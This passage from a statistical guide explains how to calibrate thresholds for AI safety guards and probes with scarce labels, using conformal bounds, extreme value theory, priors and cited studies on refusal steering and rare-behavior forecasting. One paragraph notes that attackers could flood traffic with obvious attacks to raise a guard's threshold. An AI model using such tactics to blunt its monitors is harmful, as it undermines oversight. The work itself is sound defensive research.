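In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated such studies with different sample sizes, score distributions and shares of sick patients. In each simulated study they picked the cutoff with the highest Youden's index and compared the measured accuracy with the true values. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the measured values were about 90% each in studies of 40 patients and about 86% each in studies of 200. These correspond to a Youden's index of about .80 and .72,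 compared with a true value of .68. The shape of the score distribution made little difference at a given sample size.

Results on real data are similar. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled the results of 44,503 people, 10% of whom had major depression. The best cutoff for the whole pool was a score of 8 or higher. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and tuned the cutoff on each sample.

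| People in the sample | Sensitivity overstated by (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

A sample of 100 people contains about ten with depression, close to the invented guard's eight harmful inputs. In samples of this size, the tuned cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of samples gave the correct one. Even among samples of 1,000 people, only a third did. Estimated specificity was within one percentage point of its true value on average, probably because each sample had nine times as many people without depression as with it. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, the estimate of sensitivity was off by less than one percentage point at every sample size. *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools* (Bhandari, Levis and colleagues, 2021) had reported the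 same pattern with another questionnaire, where samples of 100 gave cutoffs from 5 to 17.

Levis and colleagues drew all their samples from one population, so the best cutoff varied between samples only by chance. Researchers who find different best cutoffs in different groups of patients often conclude that each group needs its own, but chance can produce such differences. A safety team that tunes a guard separately for each customer or language on a hundred examples should expect a similar spread, even if the same threshold would suit them all.

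### What cross-validation repairs

Leaving out one example at a time is a form of cross-validation, in which the developer tunes on part of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. It mainly corrects the reported score, because each threshold is tested only on an example that wasn't used to set it.

Cross-validation doesn't improve the threshold. After the calculation above, the developer of the invented guard would still deploy .37. The corrected score is also an average over several slightly different thresholds, and it is as imprecise as any other rate measured on eight harmful examples. If those examples are all clear cases, cross-validation doesn't test how the guard handles less clear harmful ones.

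Leeflang and colleagues tried leaving out one patient at a time, smoothing the curve of sensitivity against specificity, and assuming a particular distribution. The more robust methods reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong. They conclude that reliable cutoffs and accuracy estimates need considerable sample sizes whatever the method.

The exaggeration also returns if the developer cross-validates many probes or rules and reports the best result. Guo and colleagues measured this for the commercial model Jev, using 15 to 40 ways of turning its answers into a decision on each benchmark. They picked the way that did best on half of the items, then compared its F1 on the other half with the highest F1 that any of the ways reached there. Reporting that highest F1 would have overstated performance by a median of .039, and by .176 in the worst case. With only five ways to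 choose from, the median was .011. To avoid this, the developer has to make every choice, including the choice of rule, inside each round of cross-validation.

### Ten labels on 31 benchmarks

Guo and colleagues also tested how many labels it takes to tune a threshold. On 31 benchmarks for alignment failures, they asked Jev one generic question per item and tuned the threshold for F1 on a few randomly drawn items. They measured F1 on the remaining items and repeated the draw 200 times.

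| How they set the threshold | Median F1 |
| --- | --- |
| fixed at .5 | .706 |
| tuned on 10 items | .793 |
| tuned on 20 items | .797 |
| tuned on 50 items (26 benchmarks) | .803 |
| tuned on half of the items, tested on the other half | .822 |
| best threshold for the test items | .849 |

Tuning the threshold on ten labeled examples closed about 60% of the gap between the default and the best possible threshold, and forty more examples added almost nothing. The best possible threshold, shown in the last row, can't be used in practice because finding it requires the labels of the test items.

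The improvement came from the benchmarks labeled by a fixed rule or by a language model. On the four labeled by a fixed rule, Jev ranked the items very well but rarely gave a probability above .5, and tuning the threshold on ten labeled examples raised the median F1 from .535 to .829. On the sixteen labeled by a language model, the median F1 rose from .767 to .819. On the eight with validated labels, it fell from .721 to .684.

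A low threshold does not show that the probabilities were too low. Guo and colleagues cite a result that, for perfectly calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that F1. With a best F1 of .849, that threshold would be about .42, compared with the median best threshold of .35.

With the threshold tuned on half of the items, tuning failed on ten of the 31 benchmarks. On four of these, it did no better than flagging every item. If π is the share of items that are failures, flagging everything has an F1 of

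2π / (1 + π)

which is high when most items are failures. One sycophancy benchmark had 123 failures and 27 other items. Tuning raised F1 there from .640 to .901, which looks like a great success, but flagging everything also scores .901. The four benchmarks had only 7 to 27 items that were not failures, so false alarms cost little F1.

The tuned threshold did worse than .5 on the other six benchmarks. The largest drop, from .706 to .550, was on a privacy benchmark with 18 failures among 98 items, which leaves about nine failures in each half. Guo and colleagues note that a shortage of failures can't explain all six drops, since one of the benchmarks had 102 failures. A threshold of .5 may already have been close to the best on these benchmarks, in which case tuning mostly added noise.

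Ten random items can also include too few of one class. If 12% of a benchmark's items are failures, more than a quarter of random ten-item samples contain no failures, and F1 can't be used to rank thresholds on those samples. Choosing five items of each class avoids this, but F1 then peaks at a lower threshold than it would on the original mix.

A developer who tunes on ten labels should therefore compare the new threshold with both the old one and flagging everything, preferably on labeled items that weren't used for tuning. If the new threshold isn't clearly better than both, keeping the old one is safer.

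### A shifted threshold in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues studied a case well suited to tuning. The harmfulness direction they found from ten high-resource languages still ranked prompts well in most low-resource ones, so handling the lower scores there mainly required a new threshold.

One study kept the direction fixed and tuned only the threshold for each of six low-resource languages. It chose the threshold with the best F1 on b harmful and b harmless prompts, with b ranging up to 64. At b = 0, it used the threshold from the high-resource languages. It froze each threshold before testing and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The high-resource threshold often fit badly, especially for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tuning on one or two examples per class often raised F1 on the test prompts. With so few examples, moving the threshold usually worked better than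 estimating a new direction.

With one example per class, if the harmful prompt scores higher than the harmless one, any threshold between the two scores gives a perfect F1, and the choice among them depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the AUROC is 0.9, the harmless prompt scores higher in one pair out of ten, and flagging both prompts then gives the best F1.

Flagging every prompt gives a baseline F1 of .70, because the test set for each language has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. A classifier that used ten directions instead of one had an average F1 over all budgets, including zero, of .895 for Gemma-2-9B and .815 for Qwen, but only .720 for Llama.

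Aziz and colleagues then used this ten-direction classifier to decide when to apply their steering. They measured the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, which is Youden's index for refusals.

| Model | No steering | Steering, high-resource examples only | Steering, with 32 examples per class from the language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
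| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With examples from the language, the average score over the three models was 54.5, compared with 34.0 without steering. Two earlier methods given the same data did not improve the average. Lee and colleagues' conditional steering reached 33.6. AdaSteer, which adjusts the steering strength to each prompt, reached 6.8 because it made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

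Examples from the target language raised the average for all three models and helped in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, all except Qwen in Yoruba, where the score fell from 39.2 to 38.6. But only Llama needed them, because it did worse with examples from high-resource languages alone than with no steering. Qwen and Gemma got most of their improvement from those high-resource examples.

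These gains can't be attributed to the new threshold alone. In the steering experiment, Aziz and colleagues added the 64 new examples to 4,000 from high-resource languages, then refitted the classifier and chose the threshold on the combined set. The improvement for Llama may have come largely from refitting the classifier.

A better threshold also can't fix every remaining failure. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the classifier had wrongly passed 94%, so a lower threshold could catch many of them. For Qwen that share was only 32%. In the other cases the classifier had flagged the prompt, but Qwen answered despite the steering.

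### Why F1 recovers quickly and a 1% limit does not

A simple model shows why a few labels can be enough to fix a poor F1 but not to meet a strict limit on false alarms. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed with means 0 and 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With equally many inputs of each class, the threshold with the best F1 is .85, and the threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs is 2.33. The table shows what happens when the developer misses each threshold by .3.

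| Error in the threshold | F1, aiming for the best | False-positive rate, aiming for 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .3 too low | .836 | 2.1% |
| none | .844 | 1.0% |
| .3 too high | .833 | 0.4% |

Near its maximum, F1 hardly changes when the threshold moves slightly, because the changes in false alarms and misses nearly offset each other. In the upper tail, a move of the same size doubles the false-positive rate or cuts it by more than half.

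F1 drops substantially only when the threshold is far off. If the threshold is two standard deviations too high, F1 drops to .33. A few labels are enough to detect an error that large and correct most of it, which is probably what happened in the low-resource languages and on the benchmarks where Jev's probabilities were too low. Once the threshold is roughly right, more labels improve F1 only a little.

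The sample also contains more information about the F1 threshold than about the threshold for a 1% limit. In this model, 20% of harmless inputs score above the F1 threshold of .85, so ten harmless examples usually include one or two of them. Only 1% score above 2.33, the threshold for a 1% limit, and nine out of ten samples of ten harmless examples include none. Tuning can't make up for these missing examples, so a developer who needs a 1% limit still has to collect about a hundred harmless examples for even the average guarantee.

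### Probes trained on one to ten positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim seem to contradict this, because they report the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate for probes trained on as few as one positive example. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam from Gemma-2-9B's activations and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B's. Each training set had 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

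For the five probes with the highest AUROC, the additional negatives raised AUROC by an average of .045 on spam and .055 on honesty. The detection rate at 1% false positives rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains in AUROC nearly disappeared. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the additional negatives lowered the detection rate by 3.1 percentage points.

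They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. For the five best probes, one synthetic email per real one worked best. It raised AUROC by .026 and the detection rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 kinds of probe, two synthetic emails per real one worked best. Adding many more generally hurt the probes, probably because they learned GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the synthetic emails were very similar to each other.

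These experiments are about training the score, not setting the threshold. Tyagi and Heimersheim don't explain how they found the cutoff for 1% false positives. They had no validation set, so they apparently used the test labels. That is a fair way to compare how well probes rank the highest-scoring inputs. But a developer has to set the threshold before the test, and the false-positive rate on new inputs could then be well above or below 1%.

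The developer can set the threshold using negatives kept out of training. If 299 of the 1,750 legitimate emails are set aside, a threshold at the highest score among them limits the false positive rate to 1% with 95% confidence, and 1,451 emails remain for training. On the honesty task, setting aside 299 negatives would leave only 41, so the average guarantee, which needs 99 and leaves 241, is more practical. Setting either threshold requires no positives, but the developer would still need some outside the training set to measure how many the probe catches.

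## Getting more from scarce labels

Without assumptions about the scores, a developer needs 59 independent harmless examples to certify with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 5%. A developer with only 20 can still set a threshold by assuming, for example, that the scores follow a known curve or that data from elsewhere resemble the new data. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and a small sample often won't reveal the error.

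### Assuming that scores are normally distributed

If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine the whole curve, including the part above the largest score in the sample. The developer can then use a normal tolerance limit:

t = mean + k · SD

In a normal distribution, 5% of scores lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The factor k has to be larger than that because twenty scores give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. For twenty scores and 95% confidence, k is 2.396 for a 5% limit and 3.295 for a 1% limit. With a hundred scores, k for a 5% limit falls to 1.93. For n scores, k for a 5% limit is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645·√n, divided by √n.

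The twenty harmless scores have a mean of .218 and a standard deviation of .167, so the thresholds are .62 and .77. The table compares these thresholds with those from two variants of the calculation.

| Scores used | Threshold for a 5% limit | Harmful inputs caught | Threshold for a 1% limit | Harmful inputs caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All twenty | .62 | 6 of 8 | .77 | 3 of 8 |
| All twenty, as log-odds | .71 | 4 of 8 | .85 | 2 of 8 |
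| Without the .78 | .44 | 7 of 8 | .54 | 7 of 8 |

(The first threshold is .619 before rounding, so the guard just catches the harmful input at .62.)

Without the normal assumption, twenty examples are too few to certify even a 10% limit with this confidence. But the sample is strong evidence against that assumption. The highest score is 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 3,000 normal samples of twenty would have a score that extreme. A normal curve with this mean and standard deviation would also put nearly 10% of harmless scores below zero, which is impossible for this guard. The log-odds fit a normal curve better, so the second row is easier to defend, but .78 is unusually high on that scale too.

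The guarantee can fail badly if the assumption is wrong. Suppose 1 in 20 harmless requests belongs to a group that scores around .78, and the other requests' scores are roughly normal. Then 36% of samples of twenty contain no request from that group. With such a sample, the developer would see scores much like the nineteen in the last row and certify that a threshold of about .54 keeps the false-positive rate to 1%, although the true rate is at least 5%. The method is supposed to fail in only 5% of samples.

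Even a smooth curve of the wrong shape can use up the safety margin, and the result depends more on the assumed shape as the limit gets stricter. If scores follow an exponential distribution, 3.4% of them lie more than 2.396 standard deviations above the mean, which is within a 5% limit. But 1.4% lie more than 3.295 standard deviations above it, which breaks a 1% limit even if the developer knows the mean and standard deviation exactly.

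The same calculation can limit misses. With the eight harmful scores, keeping the miss rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires a threshold of .12, at which the guard flags fourteen of the twenty harmless inputs. The assumption lets the developer calculate a threshold when the distribution-free method can't, but this threshold is hardly useful.

### Parametric Neyman-Pearson classification

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, make a similar assumption while also training the classifier. They discuss a dataset of 181 lung cancer patients, 31 of whom have mesothelioma. To limit missed mesothelioma cases to 5% with 95% confidence, the umbrella algorithm needs 59 mesothelioma patients whose data was not used in training, almost twice as many as the dataset contains.

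Their method assumes that the features of both classes follow multivariate normal distributions with the same covariance. A weighted sum of the features is then normal as well, so they can set the threshold at

(upper bound on the mean score) + z · (upper bound on the standard deviation)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% limit. The bound on the mean comes from held-out examples of the class they want to protect. The bound on the standard deviation comes from training examples of both classes, so the more common class helps too.

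Tong and colleagues ran simulations with a 10% limit and a 10% risk of exceeding it. Their smallest samples had twenty examples of the protected class, half of which went into training. That left ten for setting the threshold, and the umbrella algorithm needs 22, so only the parametric rule could return a threshold. With larger samples, the umbrella algorithm eventually made fewer errors on the other class, because the parametric rule uses a loose bound on the standard deviation. In one simulation with 2,000 features and 300 examples per class, the parametric rule never exceeded the limit in 1,000 runs, but it misclassified 82% of the other class, compared with 25% for the umbrella algorithm. All the data came from the normal model, so the comparison doesn't show how the parametric rule behaves when that model is wrong.

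Tong and colleagues also look for a better split of scarce examples between training and calibration than half and half. They try shares from 10% to 90%, use cross-validation to measure the errors on the other class, and keep the share with the fewest. This clearly reduced those errors in small samples. However, the guarantee assumes the share is fixed in advance, so it no longer strictly holds if a developer chooses the share using their only dataset.

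### Modeling only the upper tail

Extreme value theory needs a weaker assumption, because it models only the highest scores. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cutoff u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(s > u + y, given s > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far scores typically go past the cutoff, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible score. If it is zero, the tail is exponential, and if it is positive, very high scores are more common than in an exponential tail. The developer chooses u, subtracts it from every score above it and fits σ and ξ to the differences, usually by maximum likelihood. If p is the share of harmless scores above u, the threshold for a false-positive rate α is

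t = u + (σ/ξ) · ((p/α)^ξ − 1)

or u + σ · ln(p/α) when ξ is zero.

This method, called peaks over threshold, is common in anomaly detection. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) uses extreme value theory to set thresholds automatically on data streams, so the user mainly has to choose an acceptable risk of false alarms. *FourStat* (2026) also describes a variant that divides the scores into blocks and fits a related curve to the largest score in each.

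The fitted curve has the advantage of continuing past the largest score. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) points out that with N scores, the method can in principle target false-alarm rates below 1/N, where a sample percentile has no data to use. However, its experiments test only rates of 1% and 0.1%, which are not below 1/N.

*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that a very high cutoff u leaves too few scores for a stable fit, while a lower one includes scores that aren't part of the tail. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the curve to the top 2% of scores, and only if that group has at least thirty scores, which takes about 1,500 in total. The fit can also fail, as in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes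 and IoT environments* (2024), where it gave no usable parameters for some of the detectors tested.

Twenty scores are far too few to estimate ξ well. With a cutoff of .29, the invented set has four scores in the tail, and they exceed the cutoff by .03, .07, .12 and .49. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of scores in the tail, so with four scores and ξ near zero, it is about .5. The table shows the threshold for a 1% limit when ξ is zero and when it is one standard error from zero, with σ chosen to match the average excess of .18.

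| Shape ξ | Threshold for a 1% limit | Harmful inputs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −.5 | .70 | 4 of 8 |
| 0 | .82 | 2 of 8 |
| .5 | .91 | 1 of 8 |

Without the input that scored .78, the threshold for ξ = 0 would fall from .82 to .49. For a 0.1% limit, the same formula gives 1.23, a score the guard cannot produce.

Extreme value theory therefore still requires a large sample, but it can give a stricter limit than that sample would otherwise support. With 299 harmless examples, a developer can certify a 1% limit without any statistical model. A fitted tail becomes useful when they have a thousand or more examples and want a 0.1% limit, which would otherwise take 2,995.

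The assumption fails if the highest scores come from a different kind of input than the scores used for the fit. Suppose 1 in 2,000 harmless inputs belongs to a group that scores around .9. Nearly half of samples of 1,500 harmless inputs will contain none from this group, and a curve fitted to the other scores can't predict them. If the developer aims for a false-positive rate of 0.01% and the fitted threshold is below .9, the true rate will be at least five times the target.

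### Forecasting rare behavior from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the tail for a different purpose. They want to predict from a small test whether a language model will do something harmful once people send it far more queries. For each query they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the harmful behavior, and convert it to a score:

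ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. (The published equation has the wrong sign on b.)

One study generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of those queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, it also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, much as a developer does when using a normal tolerance limit.

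| Method | Average error, in powers of ten | Forecasts that were too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line through the ten highest scores | 1.7 | 34% |
| Normal distribution fitted to all scores | 2.4 | 72% |

This is good evidence that the bulk of a sample can be a poor guide to its tail. The normal fit usually made the model look safer than it was. The tail fit did better, with forecasts within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but it was still often wrong by a large factor. That can be accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to set a threshold, because a threshold that produces ten times as many false alarms as intended is useless.

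Jones and colleagues note that a forecast based on ten scores depends heavily on which queries were in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the tail. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. In the invented set, the ten highest scores are the upper half of the sample, so a line fitted to them would describe ordinary inputs as much as the tail.

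In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) later developed a more efficient way to estimate the probabilities themselves and also used extreme value theory to predict the harm from unseen queries.

### Borrowing calibration data from other tasks

A company that has already calibrated guards for many customers may know a lot about how thresholds vary, even if a new customer supplies only a few examples. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues developed a method for this situation in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (2021). Applied to guards, it works as follows:

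1. Take earlier tasks that have plenty of data, and train a model to predict the right threshold for a task from only a few of its examples.
2. Apply this model to a second group of earlier tasks. For each one, predict a threshold from a few examples and use the remaining data to measure its true false-positive rate.
3. Find the smallest amount λ that, added to every predicted threshold, keeps the average false-positive rate within the limit.
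4. Predict a threshold for the new task and add λ.

The third step includes a small-sample correction. With l tasks in the second group, λ must satisfy

(f₁ + … + f_l + 1) / (l + 1) ≤ α

where f₁ to f_l are the false-positive rates after adding λ. This is the usual conformal correction with tasks in place of examples, so the sample-size requirement applies to tasks instead. A 5% limit needs at least 19 of them and a 1% limit at least 99.

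Fisch and colleagues tested the method on predicting sets of possible labels. Each set must contain the right label with a stated probability, and smaller sets are more useful. With 16 examples for each of ten classes, standard conformal prediction can't guarantee an error rate below 1/17, or 5.9%, so for a target of 5% it always returned all ten labels. The new method returned an average of 3.8 labels for images and 1.65 for relations between people or things named in a sentence, and the sets contained the right label 95% of the time. At a 10% target, where the standard method also works, the gains were smaller: 2.85 labels instead of 4.22 for images, and 1.39 instead of 1.84 for relations.

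The guarantee holds only on average over tasks, and only if the new task is exchangeable with the earlier ones. If the new task differs systematically from them, the guarantee fails. This would happen with the low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues studied, where harmful prompts scored lower than in the languages used to set the original threshold. A developer who had borrowed only from languages like English would have had no warning that the guarantee would fail.

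### Unlabeled traffic and synthetic prompts

Real traffic can replace labels altogether when the goal is to limit false alarms. If a guard flags a share q of all inputs and a share π of inputs are harmful, then its false-positive rate is at most

f ≤ q / (1 − π)

because the worst case is that every flag is wrong. If no more than 1% of traffic is harmful, a guard that flags 1% of traffic has a false-positive rate of at most 1.01%. Even if 10% is harmful, the rate is at most 1.11%. The developer can therefore take 299 independent unlabeled inputs, set the threshold at their highest score and get almost the same guarantee as with 299 labeled ones. Cunningham and colleagues set a threshold in a similar way when they aimed to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

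Setting the threshold from unlabeled traffic requires only a rough upper limit on how common attacks are. If attacks are more common than the developer thinks, the threshold ends up too high, just as it does when attacks are mislabeled as harmless. For example, if 2% of traffic is attacks and they all score higher than the harmless inputs, a threshold that flags 1% of traffic misses half of the attacks. Attackers could cause this on purpose by sending many obvious attacks while the developer is collecting traffic. The developer also can't use unlabeled traffic to measure how many attacks the classifier catches, so they still need labeled harmful examples.

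Synthetic prompts are riskier because they may not score like real ones. They tend to be clear cases, so a threshold based on them is likely to be too low. A developer can use a thousand synthetic prompts to help choose a better threshold and then check it on twenty real ones, but only the real ones count toward a guarantee. If the guard flags none of the twenty, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is 13.9%, the same as without the synthetic prompts. If it flags one, the limit is 21.6%.

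### Using every label twice

Splitting a small labeled set between training and calibration wastes much of it. If a developer calibrates on only ten of twenty harmless examples, the lowest average false-positive rate they can guarantee rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

*CAOS* (Waldron, 2026) avoids splitting the labeled examples when the model learns from an example in the prompt. Each labeled example, used as the only demonstration, produces its own predictor, which scores how badly a proposed label fits a new input. The method adds up the three lowest scores so that only the most relevant demonstrations count. To calibrate, it scores each labeled example using all the others as demonstrations, then sets the threshold at the usual conformal rank.

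The scores aren't exchangeable, because a new input has n demonstrations and each calibration example has only n − 1. Waldron proves that the average guarantee holds anyway. Adding a demonstration never raises the sum of the three lowest scores, so the calibration scores and the threshold are at least as high as they would be in a fully symmetric version of the method. If the developer tests whether an input fits the label "harmless", a threshold that is too high produces fewer false alarms than the limit allows.

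In experiments on facial landmarks and text classification, Waldron got substantially smaller prediction sets than with a split. The method lets the developer count every example toward the minimum sample size for calibration, but it doesn't lower that minimum. The proof also depends on how the scores are combined. It would fail with an average over all demonstrations, for example, because an additional demonstration could raise the score.

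### Rescaling scores with a few labels

A few labels can also correct the score before the developer sets a threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe inputs. The detectors group these inputs into 50 to 200 clusters by the model's internal features. The simpler detector scores a new input by its distance from the center of the nearest cluster.

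These distances have different scales in different clusters. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs overall was higher than every safe score in 71 of 98 clusters, and lower than the median safe score in seven. Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the score s separately in each cluster c:

g = a_c · s + b_c

The method fits a_c and b_c by logistic regression on the labeled inputs in the cluster, with a penalty for moving away from a₀ and b₀, the values that fit all the labeled inputs together. A cluster with many labels gets its own values, one with few labels stays close to a₀ and b₀, and one with no labels keeps them.

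The test data combined familiar safe inputs, unsafe inputs, and safe inputs from two new domains. Before rescaling, the simpler detector often flagged safe inputs from the new domains as unsafe, and its AUROC ranged from .27 to .75 across six language models. With labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new safe ones, the AUROC rose to between .96 and .99. With the smallest set of labels, reported as around ten of each kind, it was between .73 and .89.

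A budget of 1% still came to about 540 labels for the new safe domains and more than 600 unsafe inputs on Llama 3 8B, and the method also used half of the familiar safe inputs. The improvement was large partly because the original detector did badly on this test. Chen and colleagues note that rescaling with very few labels can make the detector worse on familiar safe inputs, where it already worked well.

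The method assumes that inputs in the same cluster need the same correction. If a third new domain falls into clusters without labels, its scores aren't corrected. If it falls into clusters where the labeled inputs were mostly unsafe, the rescaling can raise its scores. The developer still has to set a threshold on the rescaled scores, using examples that didn't go into the rescaling.

### Adding a prior

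A developer using Bayesian methods can state what they believed about the false-positive rate before seeing the sample. Suppose they take a threshold of .80 from an earlier version of the guard, and none of the twenty harmless inputs scores above it. If they considered every false-positive rate equally likely beforehand, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 13.3%. If they instead use the earlier version's record to choose a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, the posterior is Beta(1, 119) and the 95% upper limit falls to 2.5%.

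The result here depends almost entirely on the prior. If an update has raised the true rate to 10%, there is a 12% chance that none of the twenty inputs scores above .80, and the developer would then report 2.5%. Even if two did, the 95% limit would be only 5.2%, about half the true rate. Twenty examples are too few to correct a confident prior that is wrong, so the developer should also report the result with a weaker prior.

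Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, avoid choosing a prior by finding a bound that holds for all of them. They sort the losses that a threshold causes on the n calibration examples, ℓ₁ ≤ … ≤ ℓₙ, and add the largest possible loss, B, as ℓₙ₊₁. The average loss on future inputs is then at most

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + U₂ℓ₂ + … + Uₙ₊₁ℓₙ₊₁

in the sense that, whatever the prior, the true average is at least as likely as L⁺ to be below any given value. The weights U are random and add up to 1, and every way of dividing up the total is equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution). The developer can simulate them thousands of times and choose a threshold for which L⁺ stays within the limit in 95% of the draws.

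If every false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the Bayesian approach gives exactly the Beta distribution for a threshold at a given rank. It therefore gains nothing, and the 95% bound for a threshold of .78 is again 13.9%. It can help when losses vary in size. Suppose a false alarm can take a reviewer up to an hour, but the only one at a threshold of .41 takes twelve minutes, a loss of .2. The average of L⁺ is then (.2 + 1)/21, or 5.7% of an hour per harmless input, compared with 9.5% if the false alarm counted as a full hour.

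In a simulation with ten calibration examples and losses between 0 and 1, a standard conformal method with an average guarantee exceeded the target loss of .40 in 20.9% of trials. Snell and Griffiths's method exceeded it in 0.1%, although it allowed for 5%, and its average loss was .18, so its bound was much stricter than necessary. With 1,000 images that could each have several labels, their method exceeded the target in 5.1% of trials, very close to the intended 5%, compared with 43.8% for the standard method. The bound is guaranteed for any prior, but only if the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as future inputs, and the maximum loss is known.

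It is safer to put prior knowledge into the score and set the threshold by conformal calibration. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows how to do this with probabilities from a Bayesian model, and *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) extends the idea to hierarchical models for related groups. If the prior is wrong, the guard ranks inputs less accurately and catches fewer attacks, but the limit on the average false-alarm rate still holds. The minimum number of calibration examples stays the same.

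### Choosing which examples to label next

A developer who can label a few more examples and needs to meet a limit on false alarms should label a random sample of traffic and keep the harmless inputs, because every guarantee based on ranks assumes that the examples represent harmless traffic. They should also choose the number of labels in advance, because stopping as soon as the threshold looks good biases the result.

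Labeling random inputs gives the developer little information about any particular threshold, because most of them score far below it. Only a flagged input can be a false alarm, so labeling flagged inputs is far more efficient. Suppose the guard has scored 10,000 inputs from recent traffic and 1,000 of them score above .41. The developer labels a random 100 of these and finds that 90 are harmless, so about 900 of the 1,000 flags are false alarms. If attacks are rare, the false-positive rate is about 9%, with a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. Labeling 100 inputs chosen at random from all the traffic would give a standard error of about three points.

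Labels near the threshold also help improve the classifier and find requests that the labeling rules don't cover, but the developer can't simply add them to the calibration set. Suppose the developer searches the traffic for harmless inputs that score between .41 and .78 and adds ten of them to the invented set. At a threshold of .41, the measured false-positive rate rises from 1 in 20 (5%) to 11 in 30 (37%), although the guard and its traffic haven't changed. A threshold set on these thirty examples would be too high, and the guard would needlessly miss attacks.

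The standard correction is to weight each label by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the developer sampled one input in ten from a group, each label from that group counts as ten inputs. Chen and colleagues use such weights in their rescaling because they labeled a much larger share of familiar safe inputs than of unsafe ones. The developer has to record the actual sampling rates when drawing the sample, because the weights depend on them. With weighting, a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the estimate, and the simple guarantees based on ranks no longer apply.

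Weighting cannot correct for inputs that had no chance of being selected for labeling, and this affects the detection rate most. If the developer labels only inputs that score above .30, they will never find the attacks that score .10, and they will overestimate the share of attacks the guard catches. The developer therefore has to label some low-scoring inputs too. If attacks are very rare among those inputs, hundreds of labels may not turn up any, and the developer will learn more by asking people to write new attacks and seeing how the guard scores them.

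## Checking whether the threshold holds on new data

A guarantee about future false alarms covers only inputs like the calibration examples. It no longer holds when users raise new topics or write in new languages, when a developer sets the threshold on one benchmark and uses it on different traffic, or when an update to the language model changes the activations a probe uses. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only describes the old inputs more precisely.

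### How much damage a shift can do

Let P be the distribution of harmless scores during calibration and Q their distribution in use. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of scores:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The scores above the threshold are one such set, so for any threshold

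false-positive rate under Q ≤ false-positive rate under P + TV(P, Q)

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this bound for the average guarantee, and a high-confidence bound rises by the same amount. For the invented guard with its threshold at .78, a distance of .10 raises the limit on the average rate from 4.8% to 14.8% and the 95% bound from 13.9% to 23.9%. A fairly ordinary change can raise the average rate by nearly this much. If one harmless request in ten is of a new kind that always scores above .78, the average rate is .9 × 4.8% + 10%, or 14.3%.

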